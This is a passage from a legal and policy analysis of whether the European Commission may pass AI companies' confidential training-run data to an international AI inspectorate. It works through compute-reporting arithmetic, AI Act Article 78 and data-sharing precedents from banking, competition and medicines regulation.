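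Some journalists want much more of this information published. In *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026), Lighthouse Reports argues that the Commission is breaching an international treaty on access to environmental information by publishing efficiency labels but withholding the figures behind them. If the complaint eventually led to publication, an inspectorate could download some of the site data. Companies would then have to assume that anyone could combine those figures with any leaked data.

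### Matching each item to a question

The minimum-information rule in nuclear safeguards suggests sending each item in the least revealing form that still answers the inspectorate's question. That form can be a yes or no, a range, a total or the full record. The sensitivity grades in this table are rough judgements, not legal categories.

| Item | Question it helps answer | Commercial sensitivity | Security sensitivity | Least revealing useful form |
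|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold notice | Has someone trained a reportable model? | Medium before release, then low | Low | Yes or no, with a date |
| Training compute | How large was the run? | Medium | Low | Range |
| Parameter and token counts | Does the declared compute fit the model? | High | Low | Yes or no |
| Training logs, including utilisation | Is the declared compute true? | Very high | Medium | Full record, read at the company |
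| Evaluation results | Did the model pass an agreed test? | Medium | High if they describe dangerous abilities | Yes or no for each test |
| Safety report | Did the company take the required precautions? | High | High | Yes or no for each precaution |
| Serious-incident report | Does an incident threaten other countries? | Medium | Very high until the company fixes the flaw | Date, type and a range for severity |
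| Whistleblower's tip | Should inspectors look at a site? | Medium | Very high for the employee | Yes or no for each site |
| Chip inventory | Could the site have done more than its owner declared? | Medium | Medium | Total for each site |
| Data centre location | Where should inspectors go? | Low | High | Full address for inspectors, region for others |
| Cloud customers | Who used enough computing for a reportable run? | High | Medium | Yes or no, with names only above a limit |
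| Model not on the EU market | Is there a large run outside the AI Act? | High | Medium | Yes or no, with a compute range |

A cloud company could keep nearly all its customers out of the inspectorate's files by naming only those that bought enough chip-hours for a reportable run. At 60% utilisation, such a run needs about 46 million chip-hours on chips like those in the example, and the company could search its invoices for customers above that limit. A customer could try to stay below the limit by spreading the work over several cloud companies, so someone would still have to compare the largest accounts across them.

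If the AI Office tells an inspectorate only that a model passed its tests, that answer is reliable only if someone at the AI Office has read the full results and confirmed that they belong to the right model. Sending less data abroad therefore means more work for the AI Office's small staff.

### How harmless fields combine

The total compute of the example run gives away little by itself, and so does the number of training tokens. Together they reveal roughly how large the model is, through a rule of thumb:

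C = 6ND,

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to run the model, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust it. Rearranging the formula gives

N = 3.1 × 10^26 ÷ (6 × 3 × 10^13) ≈ 1.7 × 10^12,

or about 1.7 trillion parameters. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, this is the number of active parameters, and the whole model may be several times larger. The estimate will also be too high if the total includes fine-tuning or the generation of artificial training data, both of which count towards the AI Act's cumulative figure.

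A competitor could use the 1.7 trillion figure to estimate the profit behind the company's prices, because active parameters largely determine what it costs to run a model. It would also know that the company used about 17 tokens per parameter, which shows how the company divided its budget between a larger model and more data.

The compute total reveals just as much when combined with the chip inventory. Chip makers publish peak speeds, so anyone who knows that 100,000 chips ran for 90 days can calculate a maximum of 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Dividing the compute total of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP by that maximum gives 40%, the utilisation that the company wanted to hide, even if no form includes it.

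A similar calculation can give the number of chips, which Annex XI has no field for. It does have fields for energy and training time, and 302 GWh over 2,160 hours is an average of 140 MW, or 100,000 chips at 1.4 kW each. The AI Office could therefore sometimes calculate the chip count itself. But when a provider does not know its energy consumption, Annex XI lets it base the figure on the computational resources used. The energy figure is then the compute figure in other units, so it is not independent evidence.

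Published totals can also reveal a single company's data. The data centre regulation allows averages for a type or size of data centre only if the group has at least three members, because in a group of two, each operator could use its own figure to work out the other's. But the regulation sets no minimum for a country's total installed power, which the Commission publishes beside the number of data centres in each size category. If a small country had ten sites of about 1 MW and the 140 MW site from the example, its published total would be about 150 MW, and anyone could estimate the size of the largest site.

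Inspectors can use the same arithmetic to catch false declarations. Erben and colleagues describe two ways to estimate training compute, one from the hardware and one from the parameters, and suggest comparing them. In the example, both give 3.1 × 10^26. If the company declared only half its chips but reported the parameter and token counts honestly, the estimates would differ by a factor of two. Inspectors should ask the company to explain any mismatch, but a match is only weak evidence of honesty because a careful cheat would invent figures that agree.

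The comparison requires the fields that a competitor would most like to see together. The AI Office could do the comparison itself and report only whether the two estimates agree within, say, 20%. The inspectorate would then have to either trust the AI Office's calculations or repeat a sample of them at the AI Office, much as the IAEA examines sensitive plant designs at the Commission.

### Ranges, and when they are too coarse

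Reporting a range makes these calculations less precise. If the company reports only that its run used between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, a competitor who knows the exact number of tokens can only estimate that the model has between 0.56 and 5.6 trillion active parameters. If the company also reports the tokens as a range, from 10^13 to 10^14, the estimate widens to between 0.17 and 17 trillion, because the uncertainties multiply. Utilisation could be anything above 13%.

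The EU already uses such ranges. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, in which they can report the amount of text as one of three bands. The highest band, more than 10 trillion tokens, is so wide that even someone who knew the exact compute of the example run could conclude only that the model had fewer than 5.2 trillion active parameters.

The bands must have an edge at the treaty's threshold. A band from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 includes runs on both sides of the threshold, so it would not show whether a run had crossed it. If states later added a cap at 5 × 10^26, they would need another edge there, because a company reporting "10^26 to 10^27" could be well within the cap or at twice the limit.

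A band can show whether the declared run is reportable and still be too coarse to reveal an undeclared one. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre registers what its chips were used for and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The example site has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP, the bottom of the band, needs 69 million. The other 147 million would be enough for an undeclared second run of 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, about twice the reporting threshold, and the company's declaration would still look correct.

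If the company reports a narrower band of 2.5 to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the declared run accounts for at least 174 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. The remaining 42 million chip-hours could produce only about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. For this purpose, a band should be no wider than the smallest run that the inspectorate wants to catch. If a company declares several runs, the combined width of their bands should stay within the same limit.

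The narrower band protects the company less. Someone with the exact token count could now estimate that the model has between 1.4 and 1.9 trillion active parameters, and someone with the chip inventory could estimate utilisation at between 32% and 45%. The inspectorate needs the chip inventory for its accounting but not the token count, so the latter should stay with the AI Office.

These calculations all assume 40% utilisation. If the company achieved 60%, the same chips could have performed 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP in the 90 days, enough for the declared run and a secret run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. No choice of band would expose the secret run, so inspectors would need evidence of what the chips did, such as the training logs.

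## What the AI Act lets the Commission pass on

As of December 2026, the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential company data with another country's regulator on certain conditions, but probably not with an international inspectorate. Most of the rules are in the five paragraphs of Article 78.

### Article 78, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 imposes a duty of confidentiality on the Commission, national market surveillance authorities, notified bodies (organisations that certify products) and any other person "involved in the application of this Regulation". The duty covers the AI Office too, because the Act treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. But an inspector who checks compliance with a treaty is not applying the AI Act, so the duty would not bind the inspectorate when it receives a file.

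*Article 78*, as published online by the Future of Life Institute, protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, "including source code". It also protects inspections and investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information. Article 113 made the confidentiality duty apply from 2 August 2025, although the institute's page gives the date as 2 August 2026.

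Source code, the program text that engineers write, could reveal how the company in the example run reached 40% utilisation, since it would include the software that kept the 100,000 chips busy. Paragraph 1 does not mention model weights, but weights that are kept secret would almost certainly count as a trade secret. A thief with them could run the model without paying to train it.

There is an exception for cases under Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, a 2016 law that protects trade secrets across the EU. Article 5 protects journalists exercising their freedom of expression, people who expose wrongdoing in the public interest, and employees who inform their workplace representatives. It also covers the protection of "a legitimate interest recognised by Union or national law". A Commission lawyer could argue that checking compliance with a treaty is such an interest, but Article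 5 is a defence for someone a company has sued and gives officials no power to send files abroad. Article 3 is more helpful because it treats a disclosure as lawful whenever EU or national law requires or allows it, though the Commission would still have to find a law that allows it to send files to the inspectorate.

Paragraph 2 allows authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and exercising their powers. They must secure the data against cyberattack and delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose.

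The deletion duty could leave an inspectorate without evidence to check. Suppose the AI Office examines the example run's training logs in 2027, accepts the compute figure and deletes the logs. If inspectors question the figure in 2029, the Office can send them its conclusion but not the evidence. Article 54 requires the EU representative of a foreign provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years, but that documentation does not have to include the logs.

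A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the Act for leaving "strictly necessary" undefined. It argues that companies, by contrast, need little evidence to invoke trade secrecy and can often delay enforcement merely by asserting confidentiality.

Paragraph 3 concerns information that national authorities share in confidence about certain high-risk systems used by the police, border guards or asylum officials. If disclosure would endanger security, the authority that wants to disclose must first consult the authority that supplied the information and the one that uses the system. This is a weak form of originator control, since it requires consultation rather than consent. Unlike a company's training logs, the technical documentation of such a system that the police develop themselves stays on their premises, and only regulators with security clearance may read it.

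Paragraphs 4 and 5 deal with passing information on, and the case for or against an inspectorate depends mostly on them.

### General-purpose models and professional secrecy

Article 78 refers mainly to AI *systems*, such as chatbots, while an inspectorate would be more interested in the *models* underneath. Articles 53(7) and 55(3) apply Article 78 to all information that the AI Office obtains through the duties those articles place on model providers. Companies send their threshold notices under Article 52, which has no such clause, but Article 78(1) is broad enough to cover the notices.

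EU officials' duty of professional secrecy comes from Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's two main founding treaties. The article protects "in particular information about undertakings, their business relations or their cost components", where "undertakings" means businesses. Because the TFEU ranks above ordinary legislation, the Commission cannot avoid Article 339 by pointing to a gap in the AI Act.

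Information in a company's file is a professional secret only if it meets three conditions, which the EU's lower court set in *Bank Austria Creditanstalt* (2006). The information must be known to only a limited number of people, its disclosure must be capable of causing someone serious harm, and the interest at stake must objectively deserve protection. The example run's compute total might fail the second condition by itself but meet it if released with the token count, because a reader with both figures can work out the model's size. An official who judged each field separately could therefore release a secret by accident.

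The Court of Justice held in *Baumeister* (2018) that business information at least five years old normally loses its protection unless its owner shows that it still matters. This does not help an inspectorate much, because the model would be obsolete by then.

Officials have good reason to take Article 339 seriously. In the 1970s Stanley Adams, a manager at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission evidence about the firm's pricing. Commission officials later gave the company copies of documents that helped it identify Adams, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In 1985 the Court held the Commission liable for half of the damage he suffered. The case is relevant to anyone considering forwarding a whistleblower's tip to an inspectorate.

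Still, the secrecy duty can yield to other legal rights. The European Court of Justice (2018) ruled that national financial supervisors may have to disclose secret information to protect someone's rights of defence, or for use in civil or commercial proceedings. The authorities and courts must weigh the competing interests. An inspectorate could rely on this balancing only if it had a legal right of its own, which it currently lacks.

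### Does Article 78(5) cover an inspectorate?

Paragraph 5 is the only part of Article 78 that expressly permits exchange with recipients outside the EU. The Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries", meaning countries outside the EU, if four conditions are met:

- the exchange is necessary;
- it complies with the relevant international and trade agreements;
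- the EU or the member state has a confidentiality arrangement with the country;
- the arrangement guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality.

The paragraph makes no exception for source code or weights, the most sensitive items, so in principle the Commission could send them to a partner regulator. But the word "regulatory" may exclude some obvious partners. The British government set up its AI Security Institute to study and test models, not to regulate companies, so a cautious lawyer might say it does not qualify.

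On a narrow reading, an inspectorate does not qualify either, because it belongs to no single country and paragraph 5 does not mention international organisations. Article 2(4) of the Act mentions them alongside the public authorities of third countries, and Article 66 asks the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, to help the Commission cooperate with both, so the drafters knew the phrase when they left it out. *Recital 167* also explains the confidentiality duty as a basis for trust between authorities "on Union and national level" and does not mention bodies outside the Union.

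The comparison with Article 2(4) is fairly weak. That provision exempts foreign authorities and international organisations from the Act when they use AI in police and judicial cooperation with the EU, which has little to do with company files. There was also no AI inspectorate for the drafters to consider in 2024. The omission may have been an oversight, but that would not permit the Commission to pass on company files.

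The best counter-argument comes from paragraph 4. It provides that the first three paragraphs do not affect the Commission's "rights or obligations" on exchanging information and issuing warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". This wording does not limit the recipients to regulators or countries, so on a broad reading the Commission could send data to an inspectorate as part of cross-border cooperation.

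But paragraph 4 preserves existing rights and obligations without creating any. If a treaty required the EU to report large training runs, paragraph 4 would stop Article 78 from blocking those reports, but without such a treaty there is no obligation to preserve. The broad reading also makes paragraph 5 almost pointless, because the Commission would not need confidentiality arrangements with foreign regulators if it could already send them anything under paragraph 4. The narrow reading is more convincing for now, though paragraph 4 will matter once there is an agreement.

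Even under the narrow reading, the Commission can give an inspectorate published information, statistics that identify no company, and company data whose owner consents to the transfer. It could also send a file to a partner country's regulator, which could forward it to the inspectorate if the confidentiality arrangement allowed onward transfer. But an arrangement that let a partner forward files freely would be unlikely to guarantee an adequate level of confidentiality.

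### EU laws that name international organisations

Other EU laws are more explicit. Euratom's reporting regulation names the IAEA as a recipient. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a chapter on sending personal data to "third countries or international organisations", and a parallel regulation applies similar rules to the EU's own institutions. Those rules would also affect transfers of AI company data, because training logs and incident reports can contain engineers' names.

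Banking law provides the closest model. Article 58a of the EU's 2013 banking directive, added in 2019, lets bank supervisors share confidential information with the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board. The requesting body must make a precise request, justify it by its official tasks and ask only for what is strictly necessary. Its staff must be bound by secrecy rules at least equivalent to those of the supervisors. Only aggregate or anonymised information may leave the supervisor's premises, and the body's staff must read the rest there.

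In the example, a rule like this would let the AI Office report how many companies had trained models above 10^26 FLOP, and let inspectors read an individual company's logs in Brussels. It would not be enough for a treaty that required the company's name and a compute range for each run, since neither is aggregate or anonymous. Banking supervisors share data so that international bodies can study the financial system, whereas an AI inspectorate would be trying to identify a particular company that was breaking the treaty.

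Article 35 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which governs checks on goods sold in the EU, lets the Commission exchange information with foreign regulators and international organisations under agreements that protect confidentiality. The AI Act applies that regulation to AI systems, but not to general-purpose models. An international body could in theory receive information about a faulty chatbot this way, but not about the training run behind it.

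### Using enforcement data to check a treaty

Even a lawful recipient may be restricted in how it uses the data. Under *purpose limitation*, an authority that obtained information for one purpose may not use it for another. The AI Office would have collected the example run's compute total to enforce the AI Act, but the inspectorate would want it to check compliance with a treaty.

The leading case comes from competition law. In the European Court of Justice's *Dirección General de Defensa de la Competencia v Asociación Española de Banca* (1992), usually called *Spanish Banks*, banks had given information to the Commission, and Spain's competition authorities wanted to use it in their own case. The Court held that the authorities could not use it as evidence but did not have to suffer "acute amnesia" about it. They could take it into account when deciding whether to open an investigation,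 but then had to collect their own proof.

The Spanish competition tribunal had asked its question in December 1990 and received the ruling in July 1992. As a result, it declared parts of its file unusable as evidence two weeks later, according to a decision published by CNMC, Spain's competition authority.

If a court applied the same distinction to AI, the figure of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP could prompt an inspection but could not prove a breach. An inspectorate with its own right to visit data centres could use the figure to decide where to gather its own evidence, but one that depended entirely on the AI Office's files could not use them to prove a breach.

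The analogy is imperfect because EU competition law entitled the Spanish authorities to receive the papers, whereas an inspectorate has no such right. The Court also relied on an explicit purpose limitation in the competition regulation of the time, and legislators can relax such limitations, as they later did with this one. Since May 2004 the Commission and national competition authorities have been able to exchange confidential information and use it as evidence, but only in competition cases and on the subject for which the first authority collected it.

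*Postbank*, a dispute over a Dutch bank's secrets, concerned whether the recipient of information could protect it. The Commission had allowed other companies to use its statement of objections, which set out its case against the banks, in Dutch courts. According to the interim order in the legal database Lexploria, the judge saw a risk that this would give more outsiders access to the information. He could not give instructions to the companies or the national courts, so he suspended the Commission's authorisation. An EU judge would be equally unable to instruct an inspectorate in another part of the world, so the data can be reliably protected only before they are transferred.

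The final judgment, in 1996, was more favourable to the Commission. The court held that professional secrecy did not bar the Commission from passing confidential information to national courts, because those courts must protect business secrets too. The Commission could refuse if a national court could not protect them. The headnotes on BAILII, another legal database, cover the Commission's legitimate grounds for refusal and the precautions it must take. To benefit from this reasoning, an inspectorate would need secrecy rules that an EU court could trust.

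Information can also travel the other way, from an international inspectorate to a regional regulator. In the Portuguese nuclear case, an IAEA discovery helped lead to a Euratom warning. But the law can restrict how the regulator uses such information. In *Otto v Postbank* (1993), also on Lexploria, the Court said that if the Commission received information from national proceedings that it could not have obtained with its own powers, it could not use it to prove an infringement that might lead to a penalty, or even to justify starting an investigation. If an AI inspectorate forced a company to answer incriminating questions that the AI Office had no power to ask, the Office might be unable to use the answers to fine the company.

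The AI Act has no general rule on reusing model data, but Article 78(2) ties deletion to the purpose of collection, and each information request under Article 91 must state its purpose. If a transfer were challenged as falling outside that purpose, the Commission could reply that the Act exists partly to protect health and safety, and that a limit on dangerous training would do the same. A court might accept this argument for an incident that threatens people in the EU, but it would be harder to accept for a routine check on whether another state had reported a training run on time.

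### What changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation of July 2026 that amended the AI Act, did not change Article 78. In the text published by the European Union, the amendments go from Article 77 straight to Article 95. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the whole Act, also shows Article 78's five paragraphs unchanged. The legislators therefore had an opportunity to add international organisations to paragraph 5 and did not do so.

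The legislators did add a strict purpose rule for certain AI systems that the AI Office now supervises directly, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Under the new Article 75a(8), in the text from the Council of the EU (2026), the Office may use information collected with its powers over those systems "only for the purpose of this Regulation". The rule does not cover information requested from model providers under Article 91. The inspectorate could argue that the legislators left that information free for other uses. A company would answer that *Spanish Banks* and Article 78(2) already restrict those uses, and would probably have the better case.

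The data may therefore be subject to different rules depending on how the AI Office obtained them. Article 75a(8) would clearly apply if the Office learned about the example run while inspecting the company's chatbot, but if it learned the same figure from the model's technical documentation, the restriction would have to come from general principles.

The European Commission has also adopted detailed procedures for model providers in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The regulation dates from 20 July and entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission's evaluation powers show how sensitive the AI Office's files could become. When the Commission evaluates a model, it may demand access to the source code, the weights and the hosting infrastructure, at any level of access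 that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Outside experts who help must comply with Article 78 of the AI Act and Article 339 TFEU.

If the Commission moves towards fining a company, that company can see the evidence, which may include other companies' secrets. But only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the unredacted file, and the Commission can require them to read it on its premises. They may use what they read only for that case or related proceedings under the Act. If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, the Commission must be told.

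The regulation also addresses some of the Oxford post's criticism. In these proceedings the Commission can require a company to justify its secrecy claims document by document. If the company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential. It may disclose information for an "overriding interest" after giving the company a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before disclosing the information.

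The phrase "overriding interest" does not allow the Commission to pass company data to an inspectorate. The implementing regulation covers only model evaluations and proceedings that may lead to fines, and it cannot give the Commission a power that is not in the AI Act. The rules for outside advisers are a good template for an inspectorate's reading room, but they are not a legal basis for one.

A second regulation, for the AI systems under the Office's direct supervision, was still a draft in the autumn. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the Commission opened a consultation on 12 October and planned to adopt it before the end of the year. The draft would also let only outside advisers see the full file. The Future of Life Institute, in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), broadly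 supports the draft but asks for stronger protection of third parties who give the Commission information. A cloud company that supplied invoices about the example run would be one such third party.

### What could be sent about the example run

Suppose the Commission has a suitable confidentiality arrangement with a partner country, that country's regulator needs the information to supervise the same model, and the company has not consented to any transfer. The table gives the likely position in December 2026.

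| Item | Partner country's regulator | Inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold notice | Yes | Only what the Commission publishes |
| Training compute | Yes | No |
| Parameter and token counts | Yes, if it needs the exact figures | No |
| Training logs | Yes, if the AI Office has them and the need is strong | No |
| Evaluation results and safety report | Yes | No |
| Serious-incident report | Yes | A warning without protected details |
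| Whistleblower's tip | Only without clues to the person's identity | No |
| Site's location and power use | Not under Article 78(5) | Public totals only |
| Chip inventory and cloud customers | Only if the AI Office has obtained them | No |

Article 78(5) of the AI Act does not let the Commission pass on the site's location and power use. These come from the EU's data centre database, which the Commission holds under energy law, and that law has its own confidentiality rule. Even the partner regulator would have to get the address from the company or a public source.

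"Yes" in the middle column means that the Commission may send the item but does not have to. The partner regulator has no right to demand it, and no deadline applies. Within the EU, by contrast, a national authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office for help. The Office must then send what it considers relevant within 30 days.

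The middle column also depends on why the partner is asking. If the partner's regulator wanted the compute total to supervise the model on its own market, the exchange would fit paragraph 5 fairly well. If it wanted the total only to check whether the EU was keeping to the treaty, the purpose problem would return, and the Commission would struggle to explain why the exchange was necessary under the AI Act.

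The inspectorate in this example needs to know only whether the run exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A model's presence on that list does not show that its run exceeded 10^26 FLOP, because the EU's presumption of systemic risk starts at 10^25 FLOP and the Commission can also designate models below that level. The AI Office could therefore know that the run used 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP and still be unable to confirm to the inspectorate that it exceeded 10^26.

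## Writing the transfer agreement

The Commission could tell an inspectorate the size of the example run if the company agreed or a new legal instrument allowed it. The four options are a waiver from the company, an administrative arrangement between officials, an amendment to the AI Act, and a binding EU agreement under Article 218 TFEU. The quickest would give the inspectorate little it could rely on, and the one that would give it a firm right to data could take about four years.

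### The legal instruments

A *waiver* is a company's written consent to a transfer. The Commission could already ask for one, because secrecy law mainly protects the company, which can give up that protection, but only for its own secrets. If the training logs revealed a chip supplier's unpublished specifications, the supplier would have to agree too.

Competition authorities have long relied on companies to waive confidentiality. The EU's competition agreements with the United States (1991), Canada (1999), Japan (2003) and South Korea (2009) do not let authorities exchange documents from their investigations without such a waiver, according to the European Commission's *Competition* press release of November 2014. A company that has fixed prices has little reason to grant one, because the documents could help a second authority fine it. A 2012 proposal published by the Council of the EU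 calls the need for a waiver the "major deficiency" of such agreements, especially in cartel cases.

An *administrative arrangement* is a written understanding between officials about how they will use powers they already have. A senior Commission official can sign one without a vote in Parliament, and either side can usually stop cooperating at any time. The arrangement cannot override a secrecy law. Under Article 78(5) of the AI Act, it could allow officials to send company data to a partner country's regulator, but probably not to an international inspectorate. The Irving Fisher Committee's *Data-sharing* (2015), a report by central bank statisticians, recommends a clear legal basis for sharing bank data. It warns that informal sharing can leave some authorities knowing less than others, which could be disastrous in a crisis.

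An *amendment to the AI Act* would need the approval of the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote. The AI Act took just over three years from proposal to adoption, but the Digital Omnibus took about eight months. Adding "and international organisations" to Article 78(5) would be a small change to the text. Article 339 TFEU would still rank above it, so the amendment should copy the condition in EU banking law that recipients have equivalent secrecy rules.

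An amendment could also let the AI Office collect data that it cannot demand today, such as chip counts. A treaty requiring the Office to send chip counts would be of little use if the Office had no power to obtain them.

*Article 218* sets out how the EU concludes binding agreements with other countries and international organisations. The Council authorises the talks, the Commission normally negotiates, and the Council decides whether to sign and conclude the agreement. Parliament must consent if the agreement covers a field in which it legislates jointly with the Council, as it did for the AI Act. The agreement then binds the EU's institutions and member states. It prevails over ordinary EU laws, including the AI Act, but not over the founding treaties.

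The EU's competition agreement with Switzerland took effect almost four years after the Council's first step, although the two sides had similar laws and got on well. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 22 April 2013 on the signing of an Agreement* (2013) dates that step to 10 December 2010. The parties signed in May 2013, and the agreement took effect on 1 December 2014. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 21 October 2014 on the conclusion of an Agreement* (2014) rests partly on Article 352 TFEU, which requires unanimity, so any member state could have blocked the agreement. An AI agreement could probably rest on the internal-market powers behind the AI Act, which require only a qualified majority, unless it dealt with national security.

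| Instrument | Who must approve | Effect on secrecy duties | Likely time | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The company | Lifts protection for that company's own secrets | Days or weeks | The company refuses the next request |
| Administrative arrangement | Senior officials on both sides | None | Months, or years with many parties | Either side stops cooperating |
| Amendment to the AI Act | Parliament and Council | Permits transfers, within the limits of Article 339 TFEU | Eight months to three years | Another amendment |
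| Article 218 agreement | Council, usually Parliament, and the other party | Can require transfers despite the AI Act, within the limits of the founding treaties | About four years in the Swiss case | Formal notice |

The EU would probably need more than one of these instruments. An Article 218 agreement could create the duty to send data, an amendment could fill the gaps in what the AI Office collects, and officials could settle the technical details in an administrative arrangement. During the negotiations, companies could sign waivers to join a voluntary trial. The trial would test the forms and the security but provide little evidence about compliance, because a company with something to hide would not volunteer.

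### Medicines inspection reports

From August 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could send the European Commission and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) full reports of its medicines inspections, including trade secrets. The FDA had held confidentiality agreements with European regulators since 2003, but these had not allowed it to share full reports, according to The Center for Biosimilars' *FDA agrees to share full inspection reports with the European Union*. The EMA's *Strengthening EU-US cooperation in medicine inspections* (2017) presents the change as part of the two sides' mutual recognition of inspections, which lets each regulator rely on the other's factory inspections instead of repeating them.

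The FDA does not need a company's consent to share its trade secrets with the two EU bodies. The text published by the FDA mentions a company's written permission only for public disclosure. A US statute gives the FDA the power to share trade secrets, and the head of the FDA had to certify that the two bodies had the authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect them. A new AI inspectorate could not meet that test on its first day because it would have no record of protecting trade secrets.

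The document is an administrative arrangement and consists mostly of promises by the EU side. It expressly creates no rights or obligations under international law, and the FDA decides what to send. According to the text, public disclosure could seriously jeopardise further cooperation, so the main sanction for a leak is that the EU might lose access to later reports.

The FDA also kept control over where the trade secrets it shared could go next. The Commission and the EMA may pass them to a national medicines regulator only if that regulator has its own arrangement with the FDA. Brennan (2017) reported in *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information* that the FDA had to sign an agreement with each EU country before that country could receive unredacted reports. An AI inspectorate with a hundred member states could not work this way if each expected to read the files.

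### The Swiss competition agreement

Under the Swiss agreement, the Commission and Switzerland's competition authority can exchange some confidential company information without consent. The law firm Lenz & Staehelin describes it as the first agreement of its kind in a 2014 note, *Cooperation Agreement between Switzerland and the EU on competition law*. Switzerland also amended its Cartel Act to include rules on disclosure to foreign authorities, as Martenet explains in *Switzerland's Competition Law Relationship with the EU*.

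The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of an Agreement* (2012) contains the text as it stood ten months before signature. If the company consents in writing, either authority may transmit what the company supplied. Without consent, an authority may send investigation documents it already holds, but only if both authorities are investigating the same or related conduct and the other has requested the documents in writing. The request must describe the investigation, cite the legal provisions and, where possible, name the companies.

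Consent remains necessary for anything a company supplied under a *leniency* programme, in which a cartel member confesses in return for a lower fine. Few companies would confess to one authority if it then passed the confession to another that had promised them nothing. The AI Office may face a similar problem with companies that volunteer information about a dangerous incident.

The requirement that both authorities be investigating the same conduct suits competition cases, where each already suspects something. An AI inspectorate would also need data for routine checks, before it suspected anything. Under an agreement copied from the Swiss text, the inspectorate could not ask for the example run's compute total until it had opened an investigation.

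### The banks' data hub

The International Data Hub, launched in 2013 at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, more closely resembles the chain from company to regulator to international body. Large banks report to their home supervisors, who send the data to the hub and receive confidential reports in return. In October 2023, 25 globally important banks and five domestically important ones, from 11 jurisdictions, were supplying data (Hsu, 2023, *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference*).

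The idea came from the 2008 financial crisis. Supervisors knew what their own banks stood to lose if Lehman Brothers or the insurer AIG failed, but nobody could see the total, so they began to pool their figures. Hsu later recalled, as acting head of a US banking regulator, that when fears of a Greek default spread in 2011, the report produced from this pooled data was the only way for authorities to see the total exposure.

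The hub operates under a memorandum of understanding. *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects* (Tissot and Bese Goksu) describes how supervisors assess one another's confidentiality rules before joining. *Overview of data on G-SIFIs* (Oung, 2013) lists strong controls: each jurisdiction has one vote, decisions require unanimity, and the hub shares standard reports but needs prior consent to release raw data.

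The authorities, not the banks, give that consent. According to GFMA, a banking association, the banks had a chance to comment on the reporting forms, and their associations asked for consultation on how authorities would use and protect the data. The informal route was still slow. The G20 endorsed the project after a November 2009 report, and the FSB (2013), the international board that coordinates financial regulators, announced that collection had begun in March 2013.

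International institutions waited longer for the data. *Potential use of G-SIB I-I and I-A data* (Rahmouni-Rousseau, 2014) describes a plan to share it first with home supervisors, then with central banks, and finally with the BIS, the FSB and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Tissot and Bese Goksu report that the parties were still settling the practical details of that last step in 2017. By 2023 the three institutions were receiving aggregated reports. The BIS states that all the home authorities must give approval before selected international institutions receive special reports.

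This gradual approach would let a new inspectorate build a record of keeping data confidential. But aggregate data would not identify a company that had broken the cap, and under a unanimity rule that company's regulator could veto the release of its file.

### What the Commission has agreed on AI data

In November 2024 the European Commission signed an administrative arrangement on AI safety with Singapore. According to *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), it connects the AI Office with Singapore's media regulator and its AI Safety Institute. The Commission lists the arrangement's subjects as information exchanges, best practices, joint testing, benchmarks, standards and research, which are mostly about how to test models. Officials could rely on the arrangement to send the example run's logs to Singapore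 only if it also guaranteed adequate confidentiality for company data.

The AI Office also belongs to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as Belfield notes. Membership helps its staff compare methods with colleagues abroad, but it does not satisfy Article 78(5) by itself. The same is true of much other cooperation. For example, sharing a supercomputer does not entitle either partner to read the other's regulatory files. *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU's links with twelve partners in infrastructure, research, talent and commerce, as well as government agreements.

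Some institutes outside the EU have gone further. The British and American institutes agreed to share access to models, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describe Britain's later agreements with Australia and Canada to share information about the most advanced models.

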